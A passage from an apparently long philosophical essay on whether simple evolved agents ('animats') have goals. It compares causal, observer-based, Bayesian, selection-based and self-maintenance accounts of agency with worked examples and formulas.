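The results supported this for the one-sensor animats. Their hidden elements contributed a larger share of both the immediate causes and the whole causal chain than those of the baseline animats. On the hard task, the immediate causes involved more elements than in the baseline, but their total strength and the part of it that came from hidden elements were both lower. Over the whole chain, sensors and hidden elements both contributed more than in the baseline, but the hidden elements' share was no higher. The chains were longer and more varied in both demanding conditions.

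A harder task therefore does not necessarily increase the share of an action's causes that lie inside the agent. Juel and colleagues suggest that the one-sensor animats relied on internal states to compensate for the missing sensor, whereas the hard task required more sensitivity to context, which depended on both sensors and hidden elements. If so, a high internal share can result from poor access to the world as much as from a rich internal organisation. A person crossing a dark room from memory relies more on internal states than someone crossing it with the lights on, but does not have more of a goal.

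Two features of the study limit what it can establish. The main comparison included only the most successful one-sensor animats, from the 11 populations that did well, but nearly all the populations from the other conditions. Juel and colleagues report that this selection affected every measure of the causal chains, so part of the contrast may come from comparing exceptional animats with typical ones. They also did not settle whether a cause of a cause is a cause of the final event, which philosophers dispute. Suppose a falling rock makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves her life. It would be odd to say that the rock caused her survival. A chain of causes may contain similar links.

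### Measuring autonomy by observation

An older proposal starts from what an observer can record. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, asked how much a system's present state helps to predict its next state once the history of its environment is known. Using *V* for the system's state and *E* for the environment's, their measure is

A = H(Vₜ | past E) − H(Vₜ | Vₜ₋₁, past E),

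where *H* is entropy, the uncertainty about a state in bits, and "past E" covers a chosen number of earlier steps. The first term is the uncertainty that remains about the system when one knows only the environment's history. The second is what remains when one also knows the system's own previous state. The difference is the part of the system's next state that only its own past could have told us.

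Suppose a hidden element copies a sensor that happens to alternate between on and off. The element's previous state then predicts its next state perfectly, which gives 1 bit of information if one ignores the environment. But this regularity comes from the environment. The sensor's last reading already determines the element's next state, so *A* is correctly zero.

Bertschinger and colleagues found that the measure works well when the system cannot influence its environment and the effects of the two can be separated. When the system fully controls its environment, they recommend leaving out the environment's history. An animat fits neither case. If it follows a small block, its sensor stays on partly because the animat keeps moving with the block. Researchers who include the sensor's history may attribute to the world a regularity that the animat produced, while those who leave it out may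 attribute the block's steady drift to the animat. They cannot always distinguish these cases by observation alone, so Bertschinger and colleagues also defined a "causal" version of the measure for systems whose wiring is known. In this version, an experimenter sets the system's states instead of waiting for them to occur.

Observation can also miss causes that an intervention would reveal. For example, a hidden element that holds its own state might happen to be on throughout every trial. Because it never varies, its entropy and both terms of *A* are zero. But if someone switched it off, it would stay off, which would show that its past state determines its next one.

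Albantakis compared observed and interventional versions of the measure in agents that had to follow a path using turn signals. When the meaning of the signals could change between trials, the observed measure was about 1 bit and barely differed among successful agents, while the interventional measure varied considerably among the same agents. The observed measure seemed to reflect the memory the task required, and the interventional measure seemed to reflect how each network was built.

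Interventions are the better guide to causes, but α, like cause information, depends partly on states that may never occur. In the first table, the AND gate and the gate that switches on when its inputs match respond differently only if both inputs are off. An animat that never encounters that combination will behave identically with either gate. Oddly, when both inputs are on, the cause of the motor's switching on still has a strength of 2 bits with the AND gate and 1 bit with the other. Albantakis and colleagues accept such results, partly because they hold that how likely an event was beforehand should not change what it caused. That is a good reason to ignore likelihood when identifying a cause, but it is less clear that a response the animat never makes should affect how far its actual moves are its own.

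### Acting, reacting and noise

Neither measure captures what some people mean by acting on one's own. On the FQxI forum, a reader named Tommaso asked Albantakis when a system begins to act instead of reacting. He asked what it would take for an animat to do something for no reason, such as stop catching blocks and ask her for a break.

She agreed that the distinction mattered and said that her next project would measure how strongly the system, rather than its environment, had caused an action. She pointed to a recorded trial in which an animat follows a block, turns the other way and then follows it again, so its moves depend on its internal state as well as its sensors. She added that the system would need only a little internal noise to do something for no reason. Tommaso replied that noise might be the key to agency. He said that a choice based on memory still needs something to prompt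 the agent to consult the memory, and he wondered whether random fluctuations could set off actions that seem to start by themselves.

Albantakis granted that noise could help with exploration and creativity. But if autonomy is the system's own causal power, noise does not add to it, because noise comes "literally out of nowhere". Noise lowers that power, as outside inputs do when they drive the system. She thought that Tommaso was emphasising the "free" in "free will", meaning the freedom to do otherwise, while she was emphasising the "will", which depends on one's own memories and internal structure. A close friend can often predict decisions that come from such a will. Like the autonomy she described to Rajiv, these decisions do not require indeterminism.

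The formula for α makes her point precise. When an element perfectly copies another that is on, the causal link has a strength of 1 bit. In an example from *What caused what?*, slight noise reduces this to 0.848 bits, which is the value for a copy that is right nine times out of ten:

log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.848 bits.

On the tenth occasion, the first element is on but the copy is off. The earlier state made this outcome less likely, so the outcome has no actual cause in the system. An animat that moved because of such an error would be doing something for no reason, as Tommaso wanted, but by this criterion it would not have caused the movement.

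He could answer that the noise may arise inside one of the agent's own elements. Albantakis and colleagues mention this possibility, but they also suggest that some unrecorded factor outside the system may have been responsible. The disagreement is then about whether an event is the agent's own because of where it happens or because of what it depends on. The case for dependence is stronger for goals, because a random twitch in someone's arm happens inside that person but would have happened whatever they wanted.

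### Actions that depend on stored inputs

Suppose an animat moves because a hidden element is on, and that element is on only because a sensor was on five steps earlier. The animat caused the move if only the immediate cause counts, but this is less clear if earlier causes count too, because they lead out to the sensor.

Albantakis counts a choice based on memory as autonomous. *Autonomy* (Bertschinger, 2009) supports her view, having found a close relationship between autonomy and memory using the older measure. But the autonomy it measures can fall as one includes more of the environment's history, because more of what the system has stored becomes predictable from outside. Albantakis suspects that the 1 bit she found in the path-following agents was a stored signal, and that it might shrink to zero if she included enough past sensor readings. She notes that with a long enough history,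 the measure might capture only noise.

Requiring an action to be free of all earlier input creates a serious problem. In a deterministic network, every state follows from the starting state, the wiring and the inputs received since. Discounting everything the agent has taken in therefore leaves hardly anything except random errors, which are poor candidates for its own actions. Albantakis concludes that one may discount memory when studying particular aspects of autonomy, but not altogether, because memory frees a system from the immediate influence of its surroundings.

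This makes acting from within a matter of degree, which seems right. Someone who avoids dogs because one bit her as a child is responding to an old input, but the avoidance is still hers, partly because the memory works together with much else about her, such as her other experiences and her habits. The method has difficulty capturing this contribution because it counts only the states of elements as causes. The wiring and logic that determine what an animat does with a stored input are built into the causal model, so they are never counted as causes, even though they may be what most distinguishes the animat.

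### Causes and purposes

The criterion also depends on where one draws the agent's border. Juel and colleagues treat sensors as the means by which the environment drives an animat, although the sensors are part of its network. If the sensors counted as part of the agent, every action with a cause in the network would come from within the agent. *What caused what?* leaves the question "who caused what?" to later work, because answering it requires an account of what an agent is.

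Once the border is settled, researchers can use the method to identify which internal states helped to produce a particular move and how strongly, and to distinguish a reflex from a response that depends on memory. This is useful evidence about goals, because a goal that never affected what a system did would explain none of its behaviour. But behaviour can have internal causes without serving a goal. An epileptic seizure starts in the brain, yet the movements it produces have no purpose. Conversely, a driver on a winding road steers almost entirely by what she sees, but she is still trying to get home.

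The method also cannot determine what a goal is about. Suppose the experimenters swapped the effects of an animat's left and right motors but did not change its network. Given the same state of the sensors and hidden elements, the motors would respond as before, and the causes of each response would be the same and equally strong. But the animat would now move away from blocks it would previously have moved towards.

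## The view that goals belong to an observer's description

An animat with its motors swapped would no longer look as if it were trying to catch small blocks. This suggests looking for goals in what a system does, not in how its parts cause its movements. On this view, a system has a goal if an observer can predict its behaviour well by describing it in terms of that goal, whatever its wiring.

### Goals as patterns in behaviour

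Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting a system. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed. From the *intentional stance*, one treats it as having beliefs and goals and works out what it should do given those beliefs and goals. One can predict that someone will duck when a brick flies at them without tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from the eye to the muscles.

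Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses a test from information theory to address whether the goals in such predictions are real or only convenient fictions. Listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form black and white bars with a few errors, stating the rule and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. The patterns exist regardless of who is looking, though which ones people notice depends on their senses and interests.

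The animats' goal passes this test. A list of the outcomes of an animat's 128 trials takes 128 bits, one for each catch or avoidance. Someone who knows the size of each block can reconstruct the whole list from the sentence "it catches blocks of size 1 and avoids blocks of size 3". The same sentence covers all 13 lines that evolved perfect fitness, however their networks differ. It would be right in only 56 of the 128 trials for a motionless animat, so it describes something about how the successful animats behave.

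Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one fixed rule about their neighbours. A pattern of roughly ten trillion cells could in principle work as a computer that plays chess against itself. The rule predicts every cell perfectly, but applying it means following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who recognises the pattern as a chess player can instead predict its next move by looking for a good one. This takes far less work, although the prediction may be wrong because the program may play badly. An animat has so few elements that one can follow them step by step, so describing it in terms of goals saves much less work.

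Such a pattern need not have a counterpart inside the system. Dennett produced similar pictures of bars in two ways. In one, he printed sharp bars and scattered errors over them. In the other, he started with blurred clusters of dots and repeatedly increased the contrast. A close look can reveal which process made a picture, but he argues that it can still be reasonable to ignore the difference and describe both pictures as bars. One can treat the two animats in the same way, using their wiring to explain how each produces the pattern but ascribing the goal to the pattern itself.

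### Falling entropy and the choice of boundary

In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) gives observers a larger part. She starts from the fact that goal-directed systems are flexible. A self-driving car, for example, reaches the same car park from anywhere in the city, whatever the traffic. Many starting states lead to few final states, so the system's entropy falls, meaning it takes fewer bits to specify its state at the end than at the start. Conversely, whenever many starting states reliably lead to a few final ones, an observer can call those final states the goal. A single trip is not enough to identify a goal, because it does not show that the car would have arrived from elsewhere.

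The most basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different states of the world never merge into one. A complete description would therefore lose no information. If entropy falls inside some boundary, the information about the starting state must have moved to something the observer is not tracking.

Samengo illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a small door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass from right to left but not back, until all the gas is on the left. An observer who considers only the gas sees many starting states lead to one outcome and can say that the gas "wants" to shrink. But the demon has to record where each molecule came from. An observer who includes its memory finds that total entropy has stayed the same, and so no longer has a goal to ascribe.

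The block-catching task allows a similar calculation. At the start of a trial, a small block is equally likely to be in any of 16 positions relative to the animat, so specifying its position takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. After a catch, the block is above one of the animat's three units, so specifying its position takes at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. The entropy of their relative position has fallen by at least 2.4 bits. If the observer instead records where the block and the animat are in the world, the entropy stays at 4 bits, because the block's starting position can still be worked out from its final column.

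Samengo concludes that observers create agents by choosing what to include. In her words, "Components know nothing, observers do." She adds that a system can keep reaching its goal only if it absorbs order and expels disorder, which she calls metabolism in a broad sense that includes non-living things. When entropy falls, observers ascribe a purpose only if the source of order is hidden or too difficult to model and the description predicts well. If the demon worked only some of the time, "the gas wants to shrink" would be a poor guide to the gas's behaviour.

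Samengo's argument shows that whether entropy falls depends on what one measures, but not that the observer creates the fall. Once someone chooses to track the distance between animat and block, it is a fact about the animat that this distance ends up in a narrow range. Samengo partly accepts this when she writes that observers and the world share the credit. Entropy is also an uneven guide to goals. A large block that the animat has avoided can be in any of 11 relative positions, so the entropy of its position need fall by only about 0.5 bits. Avoidance therefore looks far less goal-directed than catching, although selection rewarded both equally.

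### Weighing goals against mechanisms

If a goal description has to be useful, one should compare it with the best description that does without goals. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, do this with Bayes' rule. A "device" in their sense is a system that one describes directly by its responses to inputs. An "agent" is one that one describes by what it is trying to achieve. Starting from even odds, the probability that a system is an agent is

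P(agent | behaviour) = M_g ÷ (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability of the observed outputs, given the inputs, averaged over many possible goals, and M_d is the same probability averaged over many possible devices. The agents in their model need not be perfect. Each chooses a best action most of the time and errs at some rate, and the calculation averages over all possible error rates.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. A device could react only to what was in front of it and to its own last move, which still allowed about 10¹⁴ sets of rules. An agent's goal was to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation. Each point of difference changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

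| The triangle's path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

These results mostly match what a person would say, including about the clumsy route. But the triangle that changes direction counts as an agent only if the observer allows agents to change their goals. Otherwise, the agent figure rises from 30.3 to 92.1 and the triangle counts as a device.

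The method can be applied to the block-catcher by treating each trial as one choice, to catch or to avoid. There are four possible goals, since an agent may want to catch or avoid each size of block. For the goal that the experimenters selected for, 128 correct choices out of 128 have a probability of 1/129, averaged over all error rates. The opposite goal also contributes 1/129, because the average includes an agent that errs every time. The remaining two goals contribute almost nothing. A device has a separate error rate for each size of block, and 64 identical responses to one size have a probability of 1/65. This gives

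M_g ≈ 1/4 × (1/129 + 1/129) = 1/258

M_d = 1/65 × 1/65 = 1/4,225

P(agent | behaviour) ≈ 0.94.

Both animats get this result, since both have perfect records. But the agent model does better only because it has one error rate and the device model has two. If the observer gives the device model a single error rate and the four corresponding rules, such as "if the block is small, catch it", the probabilities become equal and the answer is 0.5.

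An observer who records every move and considers using the network's logic to predict them will reach a different verdict. Each animat's two hidden elements and two motors depend on at most four inputs, the two sensors and the two hidden elements. A table listing the output of each of these four elements for all 16 input combinations takes 64 bits and predicts every move. The goal predicts much less. A planner that knew where the block would land would need at most seven moves to get into place, so for at least the first 28 of the 36 steps, moving left, moving right and staying still would be equally good. The goal description therefore needs about 44 extra bits per trial to specify the moves, and after two trials this exceeds the 64 bits needed for the table. The gap would be smaller for a planner that had to find the block with two sensors, which shows how much the verdict depends on what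 the observer records and knows.

### Stones and thermostats

The same comparison explains why few people ascribe goals to a falling stone. Orseau and colleagues point out that "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the whole path. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without searching ahead, has a mechanical description that is a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short. Orseau and colleagues note that it is natural to take the intentional stance towards such a network even though it only reacts to the board, so on this approach a system can have a goal without internal feedback.

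Dennett's test is more lenient than this comparison, because a pattern has to improve only on the full list of data, not on every other description. The stone might therefore pass too, since "it wants to reach the ground" correctly predicts where every fall ends. Dennett can answer that not everything one can define deserves to be taken seriously. He compares a centre of gravity with the centre of the smallest sphere containing all the socks he has ever lost. Both are well defined, but only the centre of gravity is useful in science. The stone's goal is more like the centre of the sock sphere, because it adds nothing to what Newton's laws already predict.

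This answer creates a problem for the animats, because describing them in terms of a goal also adds little once their logic tables are known. If a goal-based description has to outperform the mechanical one, a visitor who knows only the results may rightly ascribe a goal to an animat that the engineer with the tables describes as a device. Orseau and colleagues accept this, since their probability is explicitly subjective. Anyone who thinks an animat cannot lose its goal when someone learns its wiring will prefer Dennett's lenient test, but will then need another way to exclude the stone.

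### Definitions that every deterministic system can meet

A stricter definition might exclude trivial goals. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, require a goal description to fit a system's internal states as well as its behaviour. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem with states hidden from the agent, sensor readings that give partial information about them, actions that may affect them, and rewards. The observer chooses a POMDP and an interpretation map ψ, which assigns to each internal state *m* of the system a belief, meaning a probability for every hidden state.

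The interpretation has to meet two conditions. When a sensor reading *s* arrives after an action *a*, the system's next internal state must stand for the belief that Bayes' rule prescribes:

b′(h′) ∝ Σₕ κ(h′, s | h, a) b(h).

Here *b* is the old belief and *b′* the new one, and κ is the probability that hidden state *h* and action *a* lead to hidden state *h′* and reading *s*. The system's output ω(m) must also be the best action for its current belief:

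ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)),

where π* is the policy that earns the most reward in the long run, with later rewards counting for less. If a hidden element's being on stood for "the block is drifting left", for example, its state after the next reading would have to stand for the correctly updated belief.

Biehl and Virgo require the interpretation to be consistent, but not to improve predictions. The hidden states and rewards need not exist outside the interpretation, and the beliefs may be wrong about the real environment. This makes the definition easy to meet. For any deterministic machine, an observer can choose a problem whose hidden state is a copy of the machine's own internal state and whose reward is 1 for whatever the machine does in that state. Under this interpretation, the machine knows the hidden state and always acts optimally. Both animats and a thermostat meet the definition in this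 way.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved a similar result for behaviour alone. They describe a goal by a "teleo-environment", an imagined environment that receives the system's actions and returns sensor readings, along with a success signal that the system cannot see. An observer may ascribe the goal if the system's behaviour maximises the probability of at least one success. Every system is optimal for some teleo-environment, if only a trivial one. A system's behaviour is the only optimal behaviour for some teleo-environment if and only if the system is deterministic. An observer can construct such a teleo-environment for a deterministic system by imagining a world in which any departure from its actual behaviour removes all chance of success.

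These attributed beliefs can also be odd. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system has already succeeded and that action A would make it succeed again, and a 10% chance that it has not yet succeeded and needs action B. It should choose B, because its choice matters only if it has not yet succeeded. McGregor and colleagues show that an observer can consistently describe such a system as updating its beliefs on the assumption that it has not succeeded, even if it has. The beliefs an observer attributes to the system therefore depend partly on the goal the observer attributes to it.

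McGregor and colleagues' theorem challenges attempts to detect agents by their behaviour, including, they say, the Bayesian method in *Agents and Devices*. Optimality for some goal cannot distinguish agents from other systems, since any deterministic system can be optimal for a goal tailored to it. The Bayesian method avoids this problem only by limiting the goals it considers or by giving complicated ones less weight. McGregor and colleagues admit that they cannot yet rank good attributions above bad ones, but suspect that limits on memory and other resources will provide a way to do so. Without such a ranking, their framework describes what it means to treat a thermostat as an agent, but deliberately leaves open whether it is one.

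### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) treat this dependence on choices as a basic feature of agency. They argue that an observer must make a choice before applying each of four conditions that many accounts of agency share. They call these four choices together a reference frame.

| Condition for agency | What the observer must choose | An example they discuss |
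|---|---|---|
| The system is distinct from its surroundings | where its boundary lies | a person holding a stick, with or without the stick |
| It is the source of its actions | which variables to include in the causal model | a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over |
| It has a goal | which goals count as meaningful | a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° |
| It adapts to its inputs | which changes in behaviour count | a fixed rule that links each input to an action |

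The argument about goals draws on a known result in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards. If the reward is always zero, every action is equally good, so any behaviour is optimal and behaviour alone can never rule this goal out. Abel and colleagues add that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Dismissing such goals requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or Dennett's appeal to usefulness.

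Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their examples don't support so strong a claim. Deciding whether an object is a planet also requires a definition, yet some definitions are more useful to astronomers than others. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument rather than a proof, and they leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. Albantakis could say that Φ is such a principle, since it derives a system's boundary from its causal structure. Abel and colleagues could answer that using Φ this way is one more choice. Both may be right, because there can be good reasons for choosing a principle, and the two sides would then have to discuss those reasons.

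### Whether the apparent intention lies in us

Albantakis agrees that the animats look like agents to us, but holds that "the reason for this lies within ourselves, not within the animats". Watching them affects mechanisms in our brains that probably evolved to treat directed behaviour as goal-directed because doing so was useful. In her view, our reaction is no evidence that anything matters to the animats.

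The observer's brain cannot fully explain why the description works, because the same observer would find that "it tries to catch small blocks" fails for a motionless animat. Dennett makes a related point that nobody has become rich by betting on the patterns people believe they see in astrology, whereas people successfully predict one another from their beliefs and desires every day. Albantakis can accept all this and still hold that an accurate description does not make the goal matter to the animat.

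A defender of the observer's view will ask what an additional inner goal would explain. For Dennett, we already learn about causes from a pattern that supports reliable predictions. A "Free Lunch" sign draws more people in New York than in Tokyo, and explaining this requires knowing what passers-by understand and want, not the colour of the letters. If we can already learn from the goal description what an animat will achieve and how it differs from a motionless one, the inner goal seems to add nothing.

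The reply is persuasive for animats but less so for people. A person has desires even if nobody has ever described them, and failing to satisfy them can hurt. Samengo acknowledges that we experience our own purposes "in a most irrefutable manner". She suggests that the self is a compressed description that a brain makes of itself, but admits that she cannot complete this account. Her version also faces a regress, because she holds that observing goals is goal-directed. If every goal needs an observer, then the observer's goal needs one too, unless observers can observe their own goals.

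Dennett avoids this regress because his patterns exist whether or not anyone describes them. But his view gives no special role to what a goal is like for the system that has it, which is what Albantakis wants to explain. Suppose experimenters made a small block reverse direction halfway down, and the feedforward animat still caught it while the recurrent one did not. Someone who follows Dennett would then have a reason to ascribe the more robust goal to the feedforward animat, but Albantakis would not change her verdict, because neither network's wiring would have changed.

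## The view that goals come from selection or self-maintenance

Some philosophers and biologists identify a system's goals by its history rather than its current wiring or behaviour. They hold that its goals are the things that selection favoured its ancestors for doing. Others hold that its goals are the things it must achieve to keep existing. These accounts are easy to confuse because living things usually satisfy both. A bacterium swims towards food because its ancestors survived by doing so, and it will starve if it stops. The animats satisfy only the selection account, since selection shaped both networks but neither animat has to do anything to keep existing.

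### Goals as selected effects

On the selected-effects account of the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, pumping blood is the heart's function and its thumping noise is not, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping. Barandiaran and Rama note in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that most attempts to ground meaning in biology still rely on this account. Part of its appeal is that it explains error. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, so we can say it is failing.

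The same reasoning applies to what a signal means. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) gives the well-known example of a frog that snaps its tongue at small black spots. In the frog's evolutionary past, such spots tended to be flies, which were good for frogs to eat. On the selected-effects account, a black spot therefore means a fly to the frog.

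On this account, both animats have goals, because selection favoured their ancestors for catching small blocks and avoiding large ones. Under it, feedback between a network's hidden elements does not affect whether the animat has goals.

Having a function is not quite the same as having a goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. He also discusses the philosopher Ernest Nagel's objection that the knee reflex is genetically programmed but not directed at a goal. When a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two can differ. Some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day in response to light, and one could say their goal is to keep the light around them constant. Okasha thinks selection probably favoured this movement for something correlated with light intensity, such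 as avoiding predators.

A similar problem arises for the animats. A block of size 2, like a block of size 1, is too narrow to turn on both of an animat's sensors. Suppose that one of the animats also caught blocks of size 2, which its ancestors never met. Its goal could be to catch blocks of size 1, or to catch any block too narrow to turn on both sensors. Every block that its ancestors benefited from catching fits both descriptions, so we can't tell from the history of selection which goal it had.

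### Whether it matters who wrote the rule

Albantakis calls the selection rule the animats' one "purpose", but she puts the word in quotation marks because the experimenters programmed the rule. Her essay opens with a scientist who sets the goals for survival "in god-like fashion" and waits to see what will evolve. Calling small blocks food and large blocks danger therefore only states an extrinsic goal.

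The objection needs more than the fact that somebody wrote the rule. Shepherds chose which dogs to breed, yet a sheepdog's urge to herd still seems to be its own. A stronger objection, which also arose over the animats' borders, is that nothing inside an existing animat depends on the rule. If the experimenters reversed it overnight, every animat would go on moving exactly as before. The same is true of natural selection, since a frog whose pond has lost its flies still snaps at black spots. So if the objection works, it applies to selection in general, not only to selection in a computer.

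A chance duplicate makes the problem clearer. A random number generator could in principle produce the recurrent animat's genome, though even for a genome of only 1,000 numbers the odds are about one in 10^2,408. The resulting animat would have the same network, the same Φ and the same perfect record, but on the selected-effects account it would have no goal because it would have no ancestors.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject the selected-effects account partly because it depends on a system's history. They want a definition based on how a system currently behaves in its environment. They also find it unclear how to apply the account to protocells or synthetic organisms.

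A defender of this view can accept that the duplicate has no goal. If an evolved animat gets 118 of its 128 trials right, the other ten are mistakes because the animat fails to do what selection favoured. A chance-made copy has no such standard to fall short of, and just overlaps with some blocks and misses others. This reply has some merit, but it means that goals do little to explain what a system does next. In the line that led to the recurrent animat, the first animat to get a perfect score was as accurate as its descendants, although selection had not yet favoured the mutation responsible. Its history explains why animats like it became more common, but its network and inputs are enough to predict its next move.

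### Rovelli's combination of correlation and survival

The physicist Carlo Rovelli, who shared first prize with Albantakis, tried to define meaning without relying on an observer. Rovelli (2016), in *Meaning = Information + Evolution*, begins with correlation. If one system can be in N_A states and another in N_B states, but only N_AB combinations can occur together, the information they have about each other is

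S = log₂(N_A × N_B) − log₂ N_AB.

The two ends of a compass needle must be opposite poles, so only two of the four conceivable combinations of north and south are possible, and each end carries 1 bit of information about the other. Correlations like this are everywhere, and Rovelli agrees that they are not enough for meaning.

He therefore adds relevance to survival. A living thing keeps its entropy well below the level it would reach at thermal equilibrium, and Rovelli represents death as the crossing of an entropy threshold. Let *P* be the probability that the organism has crossed this threshold by some later time, and P̃ the same probability if one erases the correlation between the organism and its environment. The significance of the correlation is

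M = P̃ − P.

Suppose food is scarce and a bacterium's internal state makes it swim towards food nine times out of ten. If it dies whenever it goes the wrong way, *P* is 0.1. If the correlation is erased, it goes the wrong way half the time, so P̃ is 0.5 and *M* is 0.4. The internal state that sends the bacterium left then means "food is on the left", which is false if the food is on the right. When food is plentiful, *M* falls to zero, but Rovelli still counts the correlation as indirectly meaningful because it could matter if food became scarce.

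Rovelli's account answers one of Albantakis's objections to the representation measure *R*, that an investigator has to choose the relevant features of the world. For Rovelli, the relevant features are those that affect survival. His account does not answer her deeper objection that nothing outside a system can help make its states meaningful for the system.

In Rovelli's definition, *M* contains no term for ancestry, although his title may suggest the selected-effects account. *Does purely physical information have meaning?* (2020), a comment on his paper, treats the Darwinian element of the definition as the part responsible for meaning. Selection explains why so many organisms have useful correlations, but the definition depends only on what would happen to a given organism if it lost them. Rovelli cites the ancient idea, which he traces to Empedocles, that living structures first arose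 at random and the unsuitable ones perished. Under his definition, a bacterium that formed this way would have had meaningful information from the start.

Whether the two animats have meaningful information depends on what survival means. If it means leaving copies, both do, because erasing the correlation between their hidden elements and the blocks would lower their scores. If it means staying below an entropy threshold, as in Rovelli's formula, neither does, because missing a block brings an animat no closer to falling apart. Rovelli claims only to have found the first link in a chain from physics to the mind. *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024) returns to the idea and again uses the example of a cell, which can die.

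### Goals as conditions of staying in existence

Accounts that tie goals to self-maintenance depend on the system having something to lose. *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* (Di Paolo and Iizuka, 2007) defines an autonomous system as several processes that "actively generate and sustain an identity under precarious conditions". Each process must depend on at least one other process in the system, and may also depend on things outside it. The conditions are precarious if the processes would run down without the organisation that connects them. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals together so that the reactions can continue. If either failed, the other would soon fail too.

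This gives functions and goals a basis in the present. Barandiaran and Rama argue that the heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body rely on its pumping to maintain themselves, and the heart relies on them in turn. Its ancestors do not come into it. The two accounts therefore disagree in both directions:

| Case | Selected effects | Self-maintenance |
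|---|---|---|
| An evolved animat catches a small block | goal | no goal |
| A bacterium that formed by chance swims to food | no goal | goal |
| A salmon swims upstream, spawns and dies | goal | difficult to explain |

The salmon is a difficult case for the self-maintenance account because its journey to spawn looks highly goal-directed but ends in its death. The bacterium is an equally difficult case for the selected-effects account.

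Neither animat qualifies on the self-maintenance account. An animat uses no energy, its elements do not wear out, and a poor score reduces the number of copies made of it but does not damage it. The recurrent animat's two hidden elements depend on each other only for whether they are on or off. If someone cut the connections between them, both would still exist and still follow their logic tables. Integration, in Albantakis's sense, concerns whether parts constrain one another's states, while self-maintenance requires parts to maintain one another.

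Albantakis concludes that we should ask what a system is instead of what it does, and Di Paolo and Iizuka say almost the same about autonomy. They also agree with her that a designer's goals are extrinsic to the system. They say a system with no influence over its own organisation follows its design like a train on rails. However, they disagree with her about which facts make a system what it is.

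### Measuring how much information a system needs to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert turned the idea of self-maintenance into a measurement. They define a system's viability as its negative entropy, V = −H(X), where *X* is the state of the system. A system that is certain to be in one particular state has a viability of 0, and one that could equally well be in any of eight states has a viability of −3 bits. To find the value of the information that a system has about its environment, one scrambles the correlation between them and compares the results after a chosen time τ:

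ΔV = V(τ, original) − V(τ, scrambled).

They illustrate this with rocks, hurricanes and birds. Swapping rocks between fields makes them no more likely to crumble within a year, so ΔV is close to zero. A hurricane needs a constant flow of energy from a warm ocean to a cold atmosphere, but moving it to another patch of warm ocean makes little difference to its survival over an hour. A bird that has hidden food for the winter, however, is more likely to die if it is moved to an unfamiliar forest, where its memories are useless. ΔV can also be negative, as it is for a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it, because the bacterium would do better without the information.

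One can also scramble the information bit by bit. Suppose the bird remembers which of four trees holds its food (2 bits) and which of two trees it slept in last night (1 bit). Scrambling the memory of where it slept does no harm, but scrambling either of the other bits does. So 2 of its 3 bits are semantic information, the information it needs to maintain itself. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define semantic efficiency as the ratio of semantic information to total information, here 2/3. A later paper, *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023), applies the method to a simulated forager and reports that some of the information passing through its sensor could be lost, up to a threshold, without reducing its viability.

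Taken literally, the formula may give an animat a positive score rather than the expected zero, even though scrambling its sensors does not threaten its existence. Suppose that an animat with working sensors always ends its trials in one of two equally likely network states, and that with scrambled sensors it ends in one of eight equally likely states. Its viability falls from −1 to −3, so its score is 2 bits, although it is no closer to destruction in any of those eight states than in the original two.

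Low entropy is only a stand-in for existence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose it because a system whose states are widely spread cannot have a high probability of staying within a small set of viable ones, and they allow for other measures of viability. If fitness were used for the animats, the experimenter would be supplying the goal, which is what Kolchinsky and Wolpert criticise in theories that begin with a goal assigned from outside. The result also depends on where one draws the system's boundary, how long one waits and which starting conditions one includes. They suggest choosing these to maximise the measures of semantic information. This is principled but, like the use of Φ to draw borders, still needs a defence.

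### Simulated agents that develop preferences

Di Paolo and Iizuka first built an agent as an example of how not to put something at stake inside an artificial agent. It catches or avoids falling circles and diamonds, much as the animats do with blocks, and an external signal specifies which shape to catch. The best agents succeeded more than 85% of the time. They then replaced the external signal with a small oscillating circuit of two neurons, whose output depends on its own rhythm and on what the agent sees. With this circuit, the agent sometimes catches circles and sometimes avoids them, as if it were choosing its own goals.

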